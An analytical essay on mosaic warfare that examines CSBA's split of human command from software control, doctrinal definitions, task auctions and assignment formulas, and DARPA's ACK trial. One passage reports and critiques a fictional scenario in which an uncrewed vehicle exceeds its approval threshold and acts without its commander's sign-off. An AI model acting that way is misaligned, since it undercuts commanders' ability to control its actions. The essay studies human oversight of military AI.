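# Human command and machine control in mosaic warfare

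## What mosaic warfare proposes

Mosaic warfare is a US military concept for fighting with many small, fairly simple units, some crewed and some uncrewed, which a commander combines to suit each task and recombines as the fighting goes on. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, proposed it in 2017. The name compares such a force to a mosaic because the same tiles can make many pictures and a picture survives the loss of a few tiles. Combining and recombining units during a battle requires many small decisions in a short time.

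The best-known version of the concept gives most of those decisions to software. It comes from *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. In this version, people keep command, which means deciding what a force should do, why, and at what risk. Software takes over control, which means directing and adjusting the forces to carry out what people have decided.

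### A kill chain spread over several ships

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A destroyer that meets an enemy ship can carry out the whole chain itself. Its radar finds the ship, its officers decide to attack, its missiles make the strike, and its sensors check the damage.

Clark and colleagues want to divide the functions of some of those ships among several vessels. In one of their examples, a frigate (usually a smaller warship than a destroyer) and several uncrewed surface vessels replace a group of three destroyers. Suppose one uncrewed vessel carries a radar, two carry missiles, a fourth carries jamming equipment, and the officers are aboard the frigate. The radar vessel finds an enemy ship and sends its position to the frigate. An officer there orders the attack, and whichever missile vessel has the better shot fires.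 The frigate and the vessels that take part form a force package, the set of units that work together on one task. Clark and colleagues call such a force "disaggregated" because it spreads over many units the functions that a destroyer combines in one.

The force can adapt when the situation changes. If the enemy sinks the radar vessel, the frigate can get the target's position from a drone instead, and the missile vessels can still fire on the target. Clark and colleagues place this at the end of a progression that began with the destroyer's self-contained chain. Militaries then linked a sensor on one platform to a weapon on another, but only through connections that engineers had fixed in advance. A "kill web" lets planners choose among several arrangements before an operation starts. Mosaic warfare also lets the arrangement change during the operation, which is called recomposition. In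 another of the study's examples, small drones flying with a strike fighter can switch between sensing, acting as decoys and relaying messages. DSIAC's *DARPA’s Mosaic Warfare*, an article on the website of a Pentagon information centre, compares the commander to a child who builds a LEGO spaceship from a drawer of loose pieces, without a kit or blueprint.

The study also identifies drawbacks to this approach. The frigate and its vessels must communicate to work together, whereas a destroyer can complete its kill chain without a radio link to anyone else. Small vessels also have less endurance and may have nobody aboard to repair them on a long mission. Clark and colleagues therefore expect the disaggregated part of the force to grow over time without fully replacing large multi-purpose ships, which still do better on long patrols in quiet waters.

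### Why a staff would need software

Commanders have long had staffs to work out which unit does what. Clark and colleagues argue that a staff could not do this for a disaggregated force because there would be too many elements to manage and the staff would leave most possible combinations unused.

The second reason concerns the number of possible combinations. Ten fighters that each carry their own sensor, decision-maker and weapon make ten kill chains. If any sensor can feed any decision-maker, and any decision-maker can direct any weapon, the same thirty parts make 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 chains. Dan Patt, one of the study's three authors, had made this point before. In Magnuson (2018), *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, he speaks of "thousands upon thousands of connections", each of them a possible attack that the enemy has to account for. Assigning units to tasks multiplies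 the possibilities again. If each of twenty units is assigned to one of five tasks, there are 5²⁰ possible assignments, or about 95 trillion.

The figure of 95 trillion assignments proves less than it seems to, because nearly all of them are silly and an experienced officer rejects them without looking at them. The argument therefore has to be that people reject too many options, which is what Clark and colleagues claim. They say junior leaders without a planning staff may decide badly or fall back on habit and doctrine, which an enemy can predict. A program could search the combinations exhaustively and find plans that a human staff would not normally consider. Some of these might have a lower chance of success on paper than the textbook approach but work better because the enemy does not expect them.

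Clark and colleagues assume that jamming will cut many units off from headquarters, leaving very junior leaders in charge of whatever forces they can still reach. These leaders would have few or no people to help them plan, so the software would do the staff's work.

### The split in plain terms

The commander starts with an overall approach to the operation, based on strategy and what superiors want. The commander then gives the control system (software the study calls the "machine-enabled control system") a list of tasks, an estimate of the enemy's strength and the units it may use. The control system checks what each unit could contribute and returns one or more complete plans, known as courses of action. Each one specifies the force package for every task, the tactics and the movements. The commander picks one, or changes the tasks and runs the system again.

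Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing app such as Uber. A passenger says where to go, and the app assigns a driver who has a suitable car and can get there sooner than the others. In the military version, the commander is the passenger, the control system is the app and the units are the drivers. Each unit "bids" for tasks by sending back data such as its distance, speed and condition, and the control system gives each task to the units whose data fit it best. The comparison also covers the units' freedom of action. A driver who knows the neighbourhood can avoid a traffic jam without instructions from the app, and a drone with enough autonomy could likewise work out for itself how to carry out a simple order.

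The ride-hailing comparison describes the division of roles well. The passenger chooses the destination but has little say in the choice of driver, much like CSBA's commander. The comparison is a worse guide to how well the matching would work. A ride-hailing company can improve its software using data from a huge number of trips, and a bad match delays somebody by ten minutes. Clark and colleagues concede that there would be little training data for some military jobs, such as jamming air defence radars, and that some of it would come from simulated radars. An enemy would also try to corrupt the system, which passengers don't usually do. A later report from the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, warns that an opponent could use feints and probes to teach an unsupervised algorithm that bad plans work.

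In the study's division of labor, humans supply flexibility and creative insight, and machines supply speed and scale. Speed here means producing a plan faster than a staff could, and scale means handling more units and more simultaneous tasks. This is somewhat at odds with the rest of the argument, in which the machine is supposed to produce surprising plans while people fall back on habit and produce predictable ones. The two claims are consistent only if human creativity applies to the whole operation (what to threaten, where to take a risk) and the machine's novelty applies to the tactics underneath. That seems to be the intended division, since the study says the software would free commanders to concentrate on "operational art", the design of a campaign, and to spend less time on the mechanics of attacking particular targets.

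The proposal is clearer about the limits of machine control. For example, a system that determines which tasks need doing, writes its own orders and then approves its own plan would go beyond it. Within those limits, the division of work between people and machines can change. Commanders would at first examine the machine's recommendations closely, and might accept them more readily as the software built up a record. Human staffs would at first pass the orders on to the units, and later the control system could do it. A commander ten years into the scheme might therefore be doing much less than one on the first day, even though the same description would cover both roles.

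### Who proposed it

DARPA's Strategic Technology Office presented mosaic warfare in August 2017 at an event for about 300 outside innovators and entrepreneurs. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017) quotes the office's director, Tom Burns, and his deputy, Dan Patt. According to Magnuson, the two coined the term together. Their pitch was mostly about hardware and connections, with cheap systems that a force could link in many ways and accept losing.

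That announcement does not include the division between human command and machine control. Magnuson's article of the following year, which DARPA published for its sixtieth anniversary, instead has commanders choose crewed and uncrewed systems from a list and combine them into a battle plan, much as a football coach chooses players and places them on the field. In the CSBA study of February 2020, the commander only marks which systems are available, and the software chooses among them for each task. In those two years, the most laborious part of the commander's job, selecting and combining the systems, moved to the machine.

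The people who wrote the study know the military well. Bryan Clark had served as a submariner and as special assistant to the head of the US Navy, and Harrison Schramm had been a Navy helicopter pilot and operations research specialist. Patt had been deputy director of the office that launched the concept, and by 2020 he was running a robotics and AI company. DARPA sponsored the work, and two people there provided guidance. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they mean that the standard account of mosaic warfare comes from its inventors, so its favourable findings need support from elsewhere.

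Clark and colleagues write that the benefits of mosaic warfare were still "largely theoretical" and that the systems it needs did not yet exist. The three wargames they ran to test the concept assumed that engineers had solved the main technical problems, including the control software. The Hudson Institute's later report repeats the proposal for human command with machine control. It also argues that the Pentagon's existing command systems mostly move data around and do little to help anyone decide.

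### The software at the end of 2026

Part of that complaint is now out of date. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface where, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, users can identify targets, weigh possible responses and track the results. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. Harper also quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. That is an official's claim about his own department's software, and it measures the number of targets struck, not how well anyone chose them. Maven helps people find and work through targets, but it isn't a mosaic control system. These descriptions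 don't mention units bidding for tasks or software assembling force packages from the bids.

The nearest thing to that is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a program meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced on 19 November 2026 that the program had moved forward (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). In the design described in ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, commanders would state in plain language the effects they want, the limits, the timing and the order of priority, and the software would turn this into instructions for the machines. That is close to the orders that Clark and colleagues imagined. But the program is still a prize competition, and the department has not yet published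 the results.

Software that drafts whole courses of action is also still in testing. In a 2025 Air Force experiment that Collins (2026) describes in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in one hour and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. A commander who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem, so in practice the ranking determines which ones anyone looks at. In the latest round of these experiments, described in ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, developers and operators were still working out the tools together on the same floor.

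Those 300 options show where problems with the split between human command and machine control are likely to start. In principle, the commander decides and the software arranges how to carry out the decision. Whether that holds in practice depends on whether command and control are separate enough to assign one to a person and the other to a machine, whether a typed order can convey what a commander means, including how much risk is acceptable, and who is in charge when radio contact is lost. It also depends on how people respond to a machine's ranked list, how many vehicles one person can supervise, and how long anyone has to object before the missiles launch. US policy on autonomous weapons sets its own requirements for human judgment. If software does the planning for twenty years, it is also unclear where the military will find officers who can tell when its plans are bad.

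## Command and control as two separate jobs

Giving command to people and control to software makes sense only if the two are different activities. US doctrine mostly treats them as one. *Mission Command*, a paper from Joint Staff J7, which runs joint training, gives the joint definition, in which a "properly designated commander" uses authority to direct the forces given to him for a mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* opens its first chapter with the same definition. The definition has no separate part for control, and it gives authority to somebody who holds an appointment.

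Older official definitions separated the two words but put control inside command. The notes to the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* reproduce the entries from the joint dictionary of the 1990s. Command was a commander's lawful authority over subordinates, which included planning how to use forces and organizing, directing, coordinating and controlling them. Joint doctrine still describes control as inherent in command. On this reading, a commander can get help with control from a staff or a computer but can't give it up. The dictionary separately defined control as physical or psychological pressure that makes a person or group respond as directed. That may apply to leading reluctant troops, but it has little to do with choosing which drone to send.

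The U.S. Air Force and Army differ in emphasis, but neither passes control to the equipment. Under its principle of "Distributed Control", the Air Force passes authority to subordinate commanders. An older edition of the Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0*, replaced the "command and control" function with "mission command", which means telling subordinates what to achieve and why while letting them decide how. The Army stressed that mission command involved both art and science, and that it required systems and processes to support a leader who decides, directs and assesses.

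Australian doctrine comes nearer to CSBA's division. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for the Australian Defence Force, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and also decides and leads. Control is a narrower authority over part of another organisation's activities, and it covers the implementation of orders. A commander still exercises that authority, and the doctrine separates command from control without suggesting that different kinds of agent should do them.

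### Control as information coming back

The main text of MCDP 6, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control*, differs from the dictionary definition in its notes. The manual dates from 1996, and the Marine Corps still lists it as current. In the traditional picture, command and control both run down from the commander to the troops. The Marine Corps proposes that command is the exercise of authority and control is feedback, or information about what the orders have achieved. Feedback might be intelligence on the enemy's reaction, a report that a unit is running late, or new guidance from above. The commander uses it to see how far the situation differs from the goal and to decide what to do next.

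If control is feedback, handing it to software affects what the commander knows. In CSBA's design, the units report to the control system, and the commander sees the system's plans. Software would therefore sort some of the information that could reveal mistakes in the commander's orders before the commander saw it.

The Marine Corps manual on command and control opens with an invented battle. A screen in a command post shows enemy helicopters flying along a single route for six hours, but an intelligence sergeant has already checked and found that the supposed helicopters are power lines blowing in the wind. In another scene, a lieutenant about to attack a hill radios that it is unoccupied and she doesn't need the planned artillery fire. Her company insists on the bombardment anyway because the battalion wants everything to run on schedule. Software that kept bad news from a commander would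 be repeating an old human failure, and a fair test would compare the software with battalions like hers as well as with good ones.

The Marine Corps also calls it a delusion to think anyone can control a battle precisely. It contrasts a chess player, who moves every piece at will, with a basketball team, whose members cooperate. CSBA's control system is closer to the chess player, since it decides which unit does what. Part of the Marine Corps' objection is weaker when the units are drones, because it depends on soldiers being people who make mistakes and want to survive. The rest still applies, because a force can't control the enemy or the weather.

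The wish for that kind of control is old. *Command in War* (1985), by the military historian Martin van Creveld, treats the history of command as a search for certainty. Pigeau and McCann's *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* quotes his description of that search in Vietnam. While an American company commander fought on the ground, his battalion commander watched from a helicopter, the brigade commander from a higher one, and the division commander from one higher still. Senior officers used the extra feedback from helicopters and radios to micromanage small fights. In a later book, van Creveld argued that success in war depends on the ability to tolerate and use uncertainty.

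CSBA's software could either reduce or increase micromanagement. It might relieve a senior commander of detail and remove the temptation to interfere, but it might also let one officer arrange the movements of every boat in a task force from headquarters. That would repeat the micromanagement seen in Vietnam, with better technology.

### Command as human will

Pigeau and McCann, two Canadian defence scientists, wanted definitions that separated command from control. They began work in 1993, and after a year of reading and interviewing commanders they concluded that there was little agreement on what the words meant. NATO's definition of command used the word "control", and its definition of control included ideas from command. In 2002 Pigeau and McCann defined command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", and control as the structures and processes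 that command devises to enable itself and to manage risk.

A structure narrows a problem so that people can deal with it. Terrain databases, weapon systems and the chain of command are all structures. A process, such as a plan or rules of engagement, uses these structures. Together, structures and processes make responses faster and safer, because nobody has to invent a response to a familiar event. They also reduce flexibility, because every structure rules out alternatives that might have suited the problem better. Pigeau and McCann give command the job of recognizing when a structure no longer fits and changing it.

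They illustrate will with the industrial action known as "work to rule", in which workers do only what the regulations require. Production suffers because regulations never cover all the small problems that workers normally solve. The workers are as creative as before but have lost the motivation to use their creativity. On this account, software without a will of its own would always be working to rule.

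Most acts mix command and control. A soldier commands when he decides when to pull the trigger, and controls when he watches where the shots land and corrects his aim. If somebody else tells him when to start and stop firing, that person commands and the soldier only controls. An officer who passes on an order unchanged is also controlling, whatever his rank. A pilot alone in a fighter can command with nobody to give orders to. Anyone in a military, from a recruit to a general, can command by making a new plan or changing one that no longer fits.

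So different agents can do the two jobs, as the rifle example shows, and nothing in the theory prevents a machine from controlling. But Pigeau and McCann rule out machine command at the start, by calling "only humans command" a fundamental assumption and including the word "human" in the definition. In support, they claim that only people are inventive enough, driven enough, and willing to accept responsibility.

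The claim about inventiveness can be tested. Clark and colleagues want control software partly because they expect it to find plans that officers would miss. If it does, those plans will be inventive, even though they still won't be acts of command under Pigeau and McCann's definition. The claim about responsibility looks more durable, because improving a planning program doesn't make it possible to try it by court martial.

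Pigeau and McCann think that a person's competency, authority and responsibility should rise together. They call authority without responsibility "dangerous command" and responsibility without enough authority "ineffectual command". Their example of the latter is General Dallaire, who took his peacekeeping mission in Rwanda very seriously but lacked the power to carry it out. They warn that automation could cause both problems at once. The system would hold authority that it can't answer for, and the human commander would have less authority over the results but still have to answer for them. CSBA's commander keeps the authority to reject a plan, but this helps only if he has a realistic chance of using it.

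### What CSBA puts under control

CSBA's control system chooses units and tactics, which is more than most of these definitions assign to control. Pigeau and McCann treat making a new plan as an act of command. They add in a note on military planning that a human must start the process, devise the candidate courses of action and set the criteria for judging them. CSBA's commander starts the process, but software devises the courses of action. The Marine Corps accepts that some command and control, such as guiding a missile in flight, is too fast for anything but a computer. It puts devising tactics at the other extreme, among the tasks that only skilled and experienced people can do.

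CSBA's usage is defensible. Staffs have long drafted plans, and a major who drafts one does not take command from the general who set the task and approved the result. If the control system only replaces the staff, the general still commands. But "control" is then a misleading name for the system's job, because it suggests steering forces under an existing plan, and this software would also write the plan.

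Clark and colleagues set a limit that excludes software that gives itself tasks and approves its own plans. CSBA's limit concerns a machine's authority more than its intelligence, so it resembles but doesn't quite match the distinction between narrow AI, which does a job somebody has defined for it, and general AI, which could work out for itself what needs doing. A ship's defensive gun that detects an incoming missile and fires automatically is very narrow AI, yet it picks its own targets. A far more capable system might do nothing without a person's approval.

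The limit requires a person to set the tasks and a person to approve the plan, but it also leaves open how broad a task can be. If the order is "Sink that frigate", the software only has to work out the tactics. If it is "Keep the strait open for a week", the software also has to work out which ships to attack, which to ignore and how much of the force to put in danger. A commander who gave the second order and approved the resulting plan would stay within the limit while handing over much of what Pigeau and McCann mean by command.

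### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and RAND Australia, deliberately want to give machines more freedom to act. They propose replacing "meaningful human control", a phrase used in much of the debate on autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but they find four common requirements. Operators must understand the weapon and get clear information about the situation. They must be able to intervene, with enough time to take the information in. Engineers must have tested the system thoroughly enough for its behaviour to be predictable. A framework of accountability must cover the system from design to retirement.

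Their main objection is that an operator who must always be able to intervene needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can attack, and time, which cancels the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They also think the phrase misplaces responsibility, because militaries assign it through command. They would treat the machine as a subordinate under mission command. The commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine works out the rest. Their formula is "human command, AI-supported control", which is close to CSBA's.

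Whether a machine can be such a subordinate depends on what mission command requires of subordinates. Writing for the Association of the United States Army in 2020, R. J. Bunker judged which principles of mission command a machine could meet. Hepworth and colleagues reconsidered six of those judgments.

| Principle | What it asks for | Bunker (2020) | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Confidence in both directions between commander and subordinate | No | No |
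| Shared understanding | A common view of the problem, the purpose and the risks | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Action guided by a stated purpose and end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Orders that set the result and leave the method open | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Independent action that stays within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
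| Risk acceptance | Weighing a risk and acting on it | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six ratings go up, and the argument for raising them relies on a fictional scenario. An uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery, and it gives the commander three routes to choose from. One is fast and exposed, another runs partly under trees, and the third is well hidden but slow and steep. The commander picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to favour concealment over speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't reach the commander, so it starts the detour without approval, and the commander approves it partway through.

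Hepworth and colleagues count this as disciplined initiative, but the vehicle exceeded its limit and turned out to be right because the invented scenario was written that way. With the same instructions, it could have met an ambush on the detour, and the rating would then look rash. The upgrade for shared understanding has a more basic problem. Hepworth and colleagues themselves point out that researchers measure only how well people understand the machine, and that nobody has defined the machine's understanding. Their "yes" therefore means that a commander can rely on the machine for a given job, which is useful but much less than the shared understanding expected of a human lieutenant.

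Despite the similar slogans, the machines in the two proposals have different roles. The vehicle in the story is a subordinate with one mission, while CSBA's control system assigns missions to other units, including crewed ones. Mission command lets subordinates choose their own means, so a control system that picks the tactics would take some of that choice away from human crews. Crews may dislike taking direction from a machine. Hepworth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lushenko and Sparrow, who found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed the robots than in one where the machine gave the directions.

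### Delegating the means

The most serious objection to separating command from control is that a person who only names goals has little real command. The choice of units, routes and weapons determines who will be in danger, what an attack destroys and how the enemy interprets it. A commander who leaves all of that to software is responsible for consequences he didn't choose. The story of the wounded soldier supports the objection. The commander has to weigh one soldier's chance of survival against the safety of the rest of the unit when he picks a route, even though that choice seems to be only about method. He makes that decision only because the vehicle presented the alternatives and their drawbacks.

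The usual reply is that generals have always let subordinates decide how to carry out orders. No division commander decides where each machine gun goes. Near the end of the Marine Corps' fictional battle, an exhausted general declines to read a new operation order because his chief of staff knows his intent. She has read it, so she initials it and sends it out. Soon afterwards, the general says with satisfaction that the system has worked perfectly.

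That's a good answer to anyone who thinks command requires a hand in every detail, but it doesn't show that software can replace the chief of staff. Unlike software, she is responsible for what she signs, and she knows the general well enough to guess what he would refuse. If something in the order looks wrong, she can raise it with him, however tired he is. When he delegates to people like her, command in Pigeau and McCann's sense passes down the chain with the task, because each person can interpret the order and adapt it to the situation.

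A control system could make up some of the difference by referring a choice back to a person whenever it becomes a question of ends rather than means. The vehicle in the story did try to report when the detour passed 5 percent, but only because the commander had thought about travel time beforehand. Much of what a good chief of staff would raise with a general isn't on any list of limits. An efficient route might run past a hospital, or an attack might use up the reserve that the general was saving for the next day. If the software isn't set up to check for such things, the commander has to find them in the finished plan.

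## From the commander's order to machine-assigned forces

In CSBA's design, the commander's orders to the software and the choices of the people who built the control system settle much of a plan before the commander reviews it. In an invented example, a naval officer has to get two ships full of evacuees out of a harbour before dawn. A missile battery on a headland covers the harbour mouth, and a radar farther along the coast will be able to track the ships once they leave. The officer has a dozen small units, most of them uncrewed, and a computer running the control system.

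### What the commander enters

In the procedure Clark and colleagues describe, the commander first chooses her overall approach. She might attack the battery and the radar at the same time, or send out decoys first and hope that the battery reveals its position. The control system is not involved in this choice because it starts with a list of tasks.

Next she writes a task order for each task. In CSBA's three wargames, players typed these orders into a text interface. Each order gave the task's nature, context, priority, timing and location, and the risk the commander would tolerate. In her order about the battery, the officer might give first priority to disabling the missile battery on the headland by 4 a.m., accept the loss of uncrewed units, and note as context that evacuation ships are waiting in harbour.

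The control system also needs the commander's estimate of the enemy's strength, because it sizes force packages to reach a chosen level of "overmatch", the ratio of her units' strength to the enemy's in a particular fight. If she estimates that a battery has one launcher and it has three, the software will probably send too few units and predict that they will succeed. The plan will look consistent because both errors come from the same estimate.

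The control system then identifies the units she can reach by radio and limits them to a number one person can manage. She chooses which of these the system may use. She could leave out a crewed helicopter to avoid risking its crew, or hold back two boats in case something goes wrong.

In the wargames, people also divided the work before the software ran. A command cell set the strategy, assigned missions or areas to three planning cells, and decided which cell would get the large multi-purpose ships and aircraft. Each planning cell had a third of the small units and wrote its own task orders. Players could adjust how much weight the system gave to uncrewed units and how much surveillance it included in each package.

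### Bids and awards

The units on the officer's list then bid for the tasks. Each bid reflects the unit's distance, speed and condition, its likelihood of success, and how efficiently the task would use it. Units can also propose tactics. The system goes through the tasks in order of priority and awards each one to the units with the best bids.

Computer scientists have studied arrangements like this since at least 1980, when Reid Smith published the contract-net protocol. One computer announces a task, the computers able to do it send back bids, and the announcer awards the job to the best bidder. The winner may split the job and auction off the parts. Each machine calculates its bid from information about itself, so no central computer needs a complete picture of what every machine can do. Bids are short messages, which suits a force with poor radio links.

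A drone's bid comes from a formula, and the engineers who wrote the formula decided how much a full fuel tank should count against an extra ten miles of distance. The word "auction" can mislead because the bid doesn't show how much the bidder wants something, as it does when people spend their own money.

After the awards, the control system would simulate the operation before proposing courses of action (COAs). The stand-in CSBA built for its wargames lacked a real control system's modeling and simulation. It gave players three COAs, each covering every task they had ordered for that turn, which represented two to six hours of fighting. The commander and staff then check that the plans fit the strategy and the guidance from higher command. Clark and colleagues note that this checking limits how many tasks one commander can handle.

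A player who disliked all three plans could not move a boat from one task to another, and had to rerun the system with new orders. Clark and colleagues count this as a safeguard against habitual tactics. But each new run takes time, during which units can move out of position, lose contact or sink.

Once the orders have gone out, units report when they finish a task or find that they can't. They also report any event the commander listed in the order, such as the appearance of an unexpected enemy force.

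### Two units and two tasks

Suppose the officer has only two units left, X and Y, and the control system has these estimates of each one's chance of success:

| | Task A: disable the battery | Task B: disable the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Unit X | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Unit Y | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The officer has ranked the battery first, so a system that fills tasks in priority order starts there. X has the better bid for the battery and is assigned to it. Only Y remains for the radar, with a 0.30 chance. If the system had considered the tasks together, it would have sent Y to the battery and X to the radar, with a 0.85 chance at each. The chance of success would fall by five percentage points at the battery and rise by 55 at the radar. The chance that both attacks succeed would rise from 27 percent to 72 percent, assuming the two results are independent.

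Operations researchers call the general version of this the weapon-target assignment problem. In *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), each target has a value, each weapon has a probability of hitting each target, and there is a limited stock of every type of weapon. The aim is to maximize expected damage. With units and tasks in place of weapons and targets, the quantity to maximize is:

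Σₜ v(t) × (1 − Π (1 − p(u,t)))

Here v(t) is the value of task t, and p(u,t) is the probability that unit u succeeds at it alone. The product Π, taken over the units sent to that task, is the chance that all of them fail, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one succeeds. The formula multiplies this chance by the task's value and adds up the results for all the tasks. A unit can go to only one task, and a task that gets no unit adds nothing. Such a formula is an objective function, the quantity that a program is meant to maximize.

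If both tasks have a value of 1, the priority-order plan scores 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20 and the joint plan scores 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70. The priority-order plan scores higher only if 0.05 × v(A) is greater than 0.55 × v(B), so the battery would have to be worth more than eleven times as much as the radar. The officer said only that the battery mattered more, but the assignment rule treated this as if no gain on the radar could justify any loss on the battery.

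Even an officer who did value the battery that highly should prefer to send both units there, since the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (0.10 × 0.15), or 98.5 percent. By the formula, this plan is best when the battery is worth more than about 6.3 times as much as the radar, and the joint plan is best below that ratio, so the priority-order plan is never the best of the three.

There is still a case for the rule, because it is easy to explain and guarantees that a minor task can't take a unit away from a major one. With missiles pointed at two ships full of civilians, the officer may want that guarantee. But whoever wrote the rule made that choice for her and for every later operation.

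Her only remedy in CSBA's wargames would have been to change the order. If she ranks the radar first, X wins it easily, Y gets the battery, and she has the plan she wants. But that ranking misstates her priorities. If a unit later sinks and the system has to reassign the others, it will protect the radar attack at the expense of the battery attack.

### What the score leaves out

A better rule for this small case would be easy to write. When each task needs only one unit, standard methods quickly find the best overall assignment, even for large forces. The problem becomes hard when several units can combine against one target. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) is one of many attempts at that version, which is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly as the numbers grow. Practical programs therefore use shortcuts, such as filling tasks in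 priority order, and any shortcut will favour some plans over others.

The result of even a perfect search would depend on what the objective function includes. The paper on infrastructure protection adds the cost of the weapons as a second objective. No single plan is then best, because doing more damage costs more, and somebody has to choose from a set of plans. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) assigns interceptors to targets and uses four weighting factors to set how much each measure counts toward a pairing's score. Changing a weight can change which interceptor is assigned to which target, even if the situation on the battlefield is the same.

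CSBA's figure of merit also blended two measures, the force's effectiveness against the enemy and how closely the package met the criteria in the task orders, and it had no units. Neither directly measured how hard the plan would be for the enemy to read. CSBA calculated a separate complexity score, the natural logarithm of the number of kill chains that a package could form, and used it to compare teams. Players saw the figure of merit beside each plan, but it did not include complexity, which was a main reason for mosaic warfare.

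The Hudson Institute report raises a related objection to scoring plans by their chance of success. Committing early to the plan most likely to succeed uses up forces that could have kept other possibilities open, so the report recommends plans that preserve a commander's options for as long as possible. An objective function could reward keeping options open, but someone would have to decide how much probability of success to give up for it. A junior officer in battle is in a poor position to make that decision, and will probably have to use a value that a program office chose years earlier.

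### Predicting whether a plan will work

The figures of 0.90 and 0.30 in the example also have to be estimated. A physics model can calculate whether a missile will reach a ship, and a statistical model can use hit rates from past tests. Clark and colleagues point out that more detailed models take longer to run, and that one that runs for minutes is too slow for a decision due in seconds. They propose machine learning as a faster method.

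A learned model is trained on records of earlier operations and exercises. Each record might include the units that took part, their distance from the target, their tactics, the enemy's defences, and whether the attack worked. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded results as closely as possible. The model can then estimate a new COA's probability of success almost at once, without simulating every missile.

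The amount of data available limits the choice of method. Clark and colleagues explain that deep neural networks need many examples that closely resemble the cases they will be used on. Other techniques, such as Bayesian inference, which revises a starting estimate as evidence comes in, can work with smaller sets of broadly similar data. CSBA hopes that records from US systems in realistic surroundings will let a model predict how well different but comparable equipment would perform, including the enemy's.

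That hope matters most for the unconventional plans that CSBA wants from the control system, but it is also weakest there, because those plans have the fewest records behind them. The model can still produce an estimate for an unfamiliar plan, but much of it will be extrapolation.

The training data can also bias a model against novel plans. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose training a wargaming model on doctrine, historical combat data, and the plans that came out best in tactical discussions. Such a model should be good at recognizing sound conventional plans, which might help a tired battalion staff. It would also tend to give surprising plans lower scores, because the people who supplied its examples would have done the same.

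Since a learned model's predictions are hard to trace back to its data, Clark and colleagues want every COA to come with an explanation, such as a diagram of its movements, kill chain and radio links. Wargame players asked for much the same thing, and also wanted to know how much each unit contributed. The diagram would help an officer understand the plan, but not why the model gave it a 0.85 chance of success rather than 0.60, which she needs to know if she is going to risk people's lives on the figure.

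### DARPA's marketplace

DARPA was already funding a version of the auction when CSBA published its study. The program, Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK), was meant to help a commander find and assign units from other parts of the military. DARPA's *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs* describes three obstacles. A commander who needs help can't see what the other services have available. Each service also has its own missions, so there is no common way to weigh the value of a new job against what would be lost by dropping an old one. Finally, there are many possible combinations of units, and the commander needs a quick way to compare them.

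The program adapted algorithms from e-commerce. Units would appear in a "capability marketplace", where a "virtual liaison" would connect commanders with the organisations that could supply what they needed. A supplier could offer an effect, such as blinding a radar, without revealing how it would achieve it, so that secret weapons could be included. C4ISRNET (2020) reported that Tim Grayson, then head of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, wanted the tool to identify a "good enough" option.

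The commander in CSBA's concept draws on units already assigned to her, while a customer in ACK has to request units from someone else. Human liaison officers settle such requests by arguing, and a good one knows which missions his own commander would strongly object to losing. If software makes the offers, someone has to decide in advance how much weight to give those missions. DARPA was right to list this among the program's main challenges, since it involves authority as well as computing.

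ACK's best-known trial took place from 31 August to 4 September 2020, during a demonstration of the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect sensors and weapons across the services. According to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), an air commander had to respond quickly to incoming threats. ACK analyzed thousands of options and recommended both the units for the kill chain and a "play", a way of commanding them. Once the commander had made a selection, the software sent the play to an incident-management program and a fire control system. Automated messages then scrambled fighters to intercept cruise missiles.

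In that account, a person made one selection, after the software's analysis and before the automated orders. The demonstration used live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries, which CSBA's wargames lacked. DARPA's announcement does not give the number of options the commander saw or a comparison with a human staff, so it shows that the connections worked but not that the choices were good.

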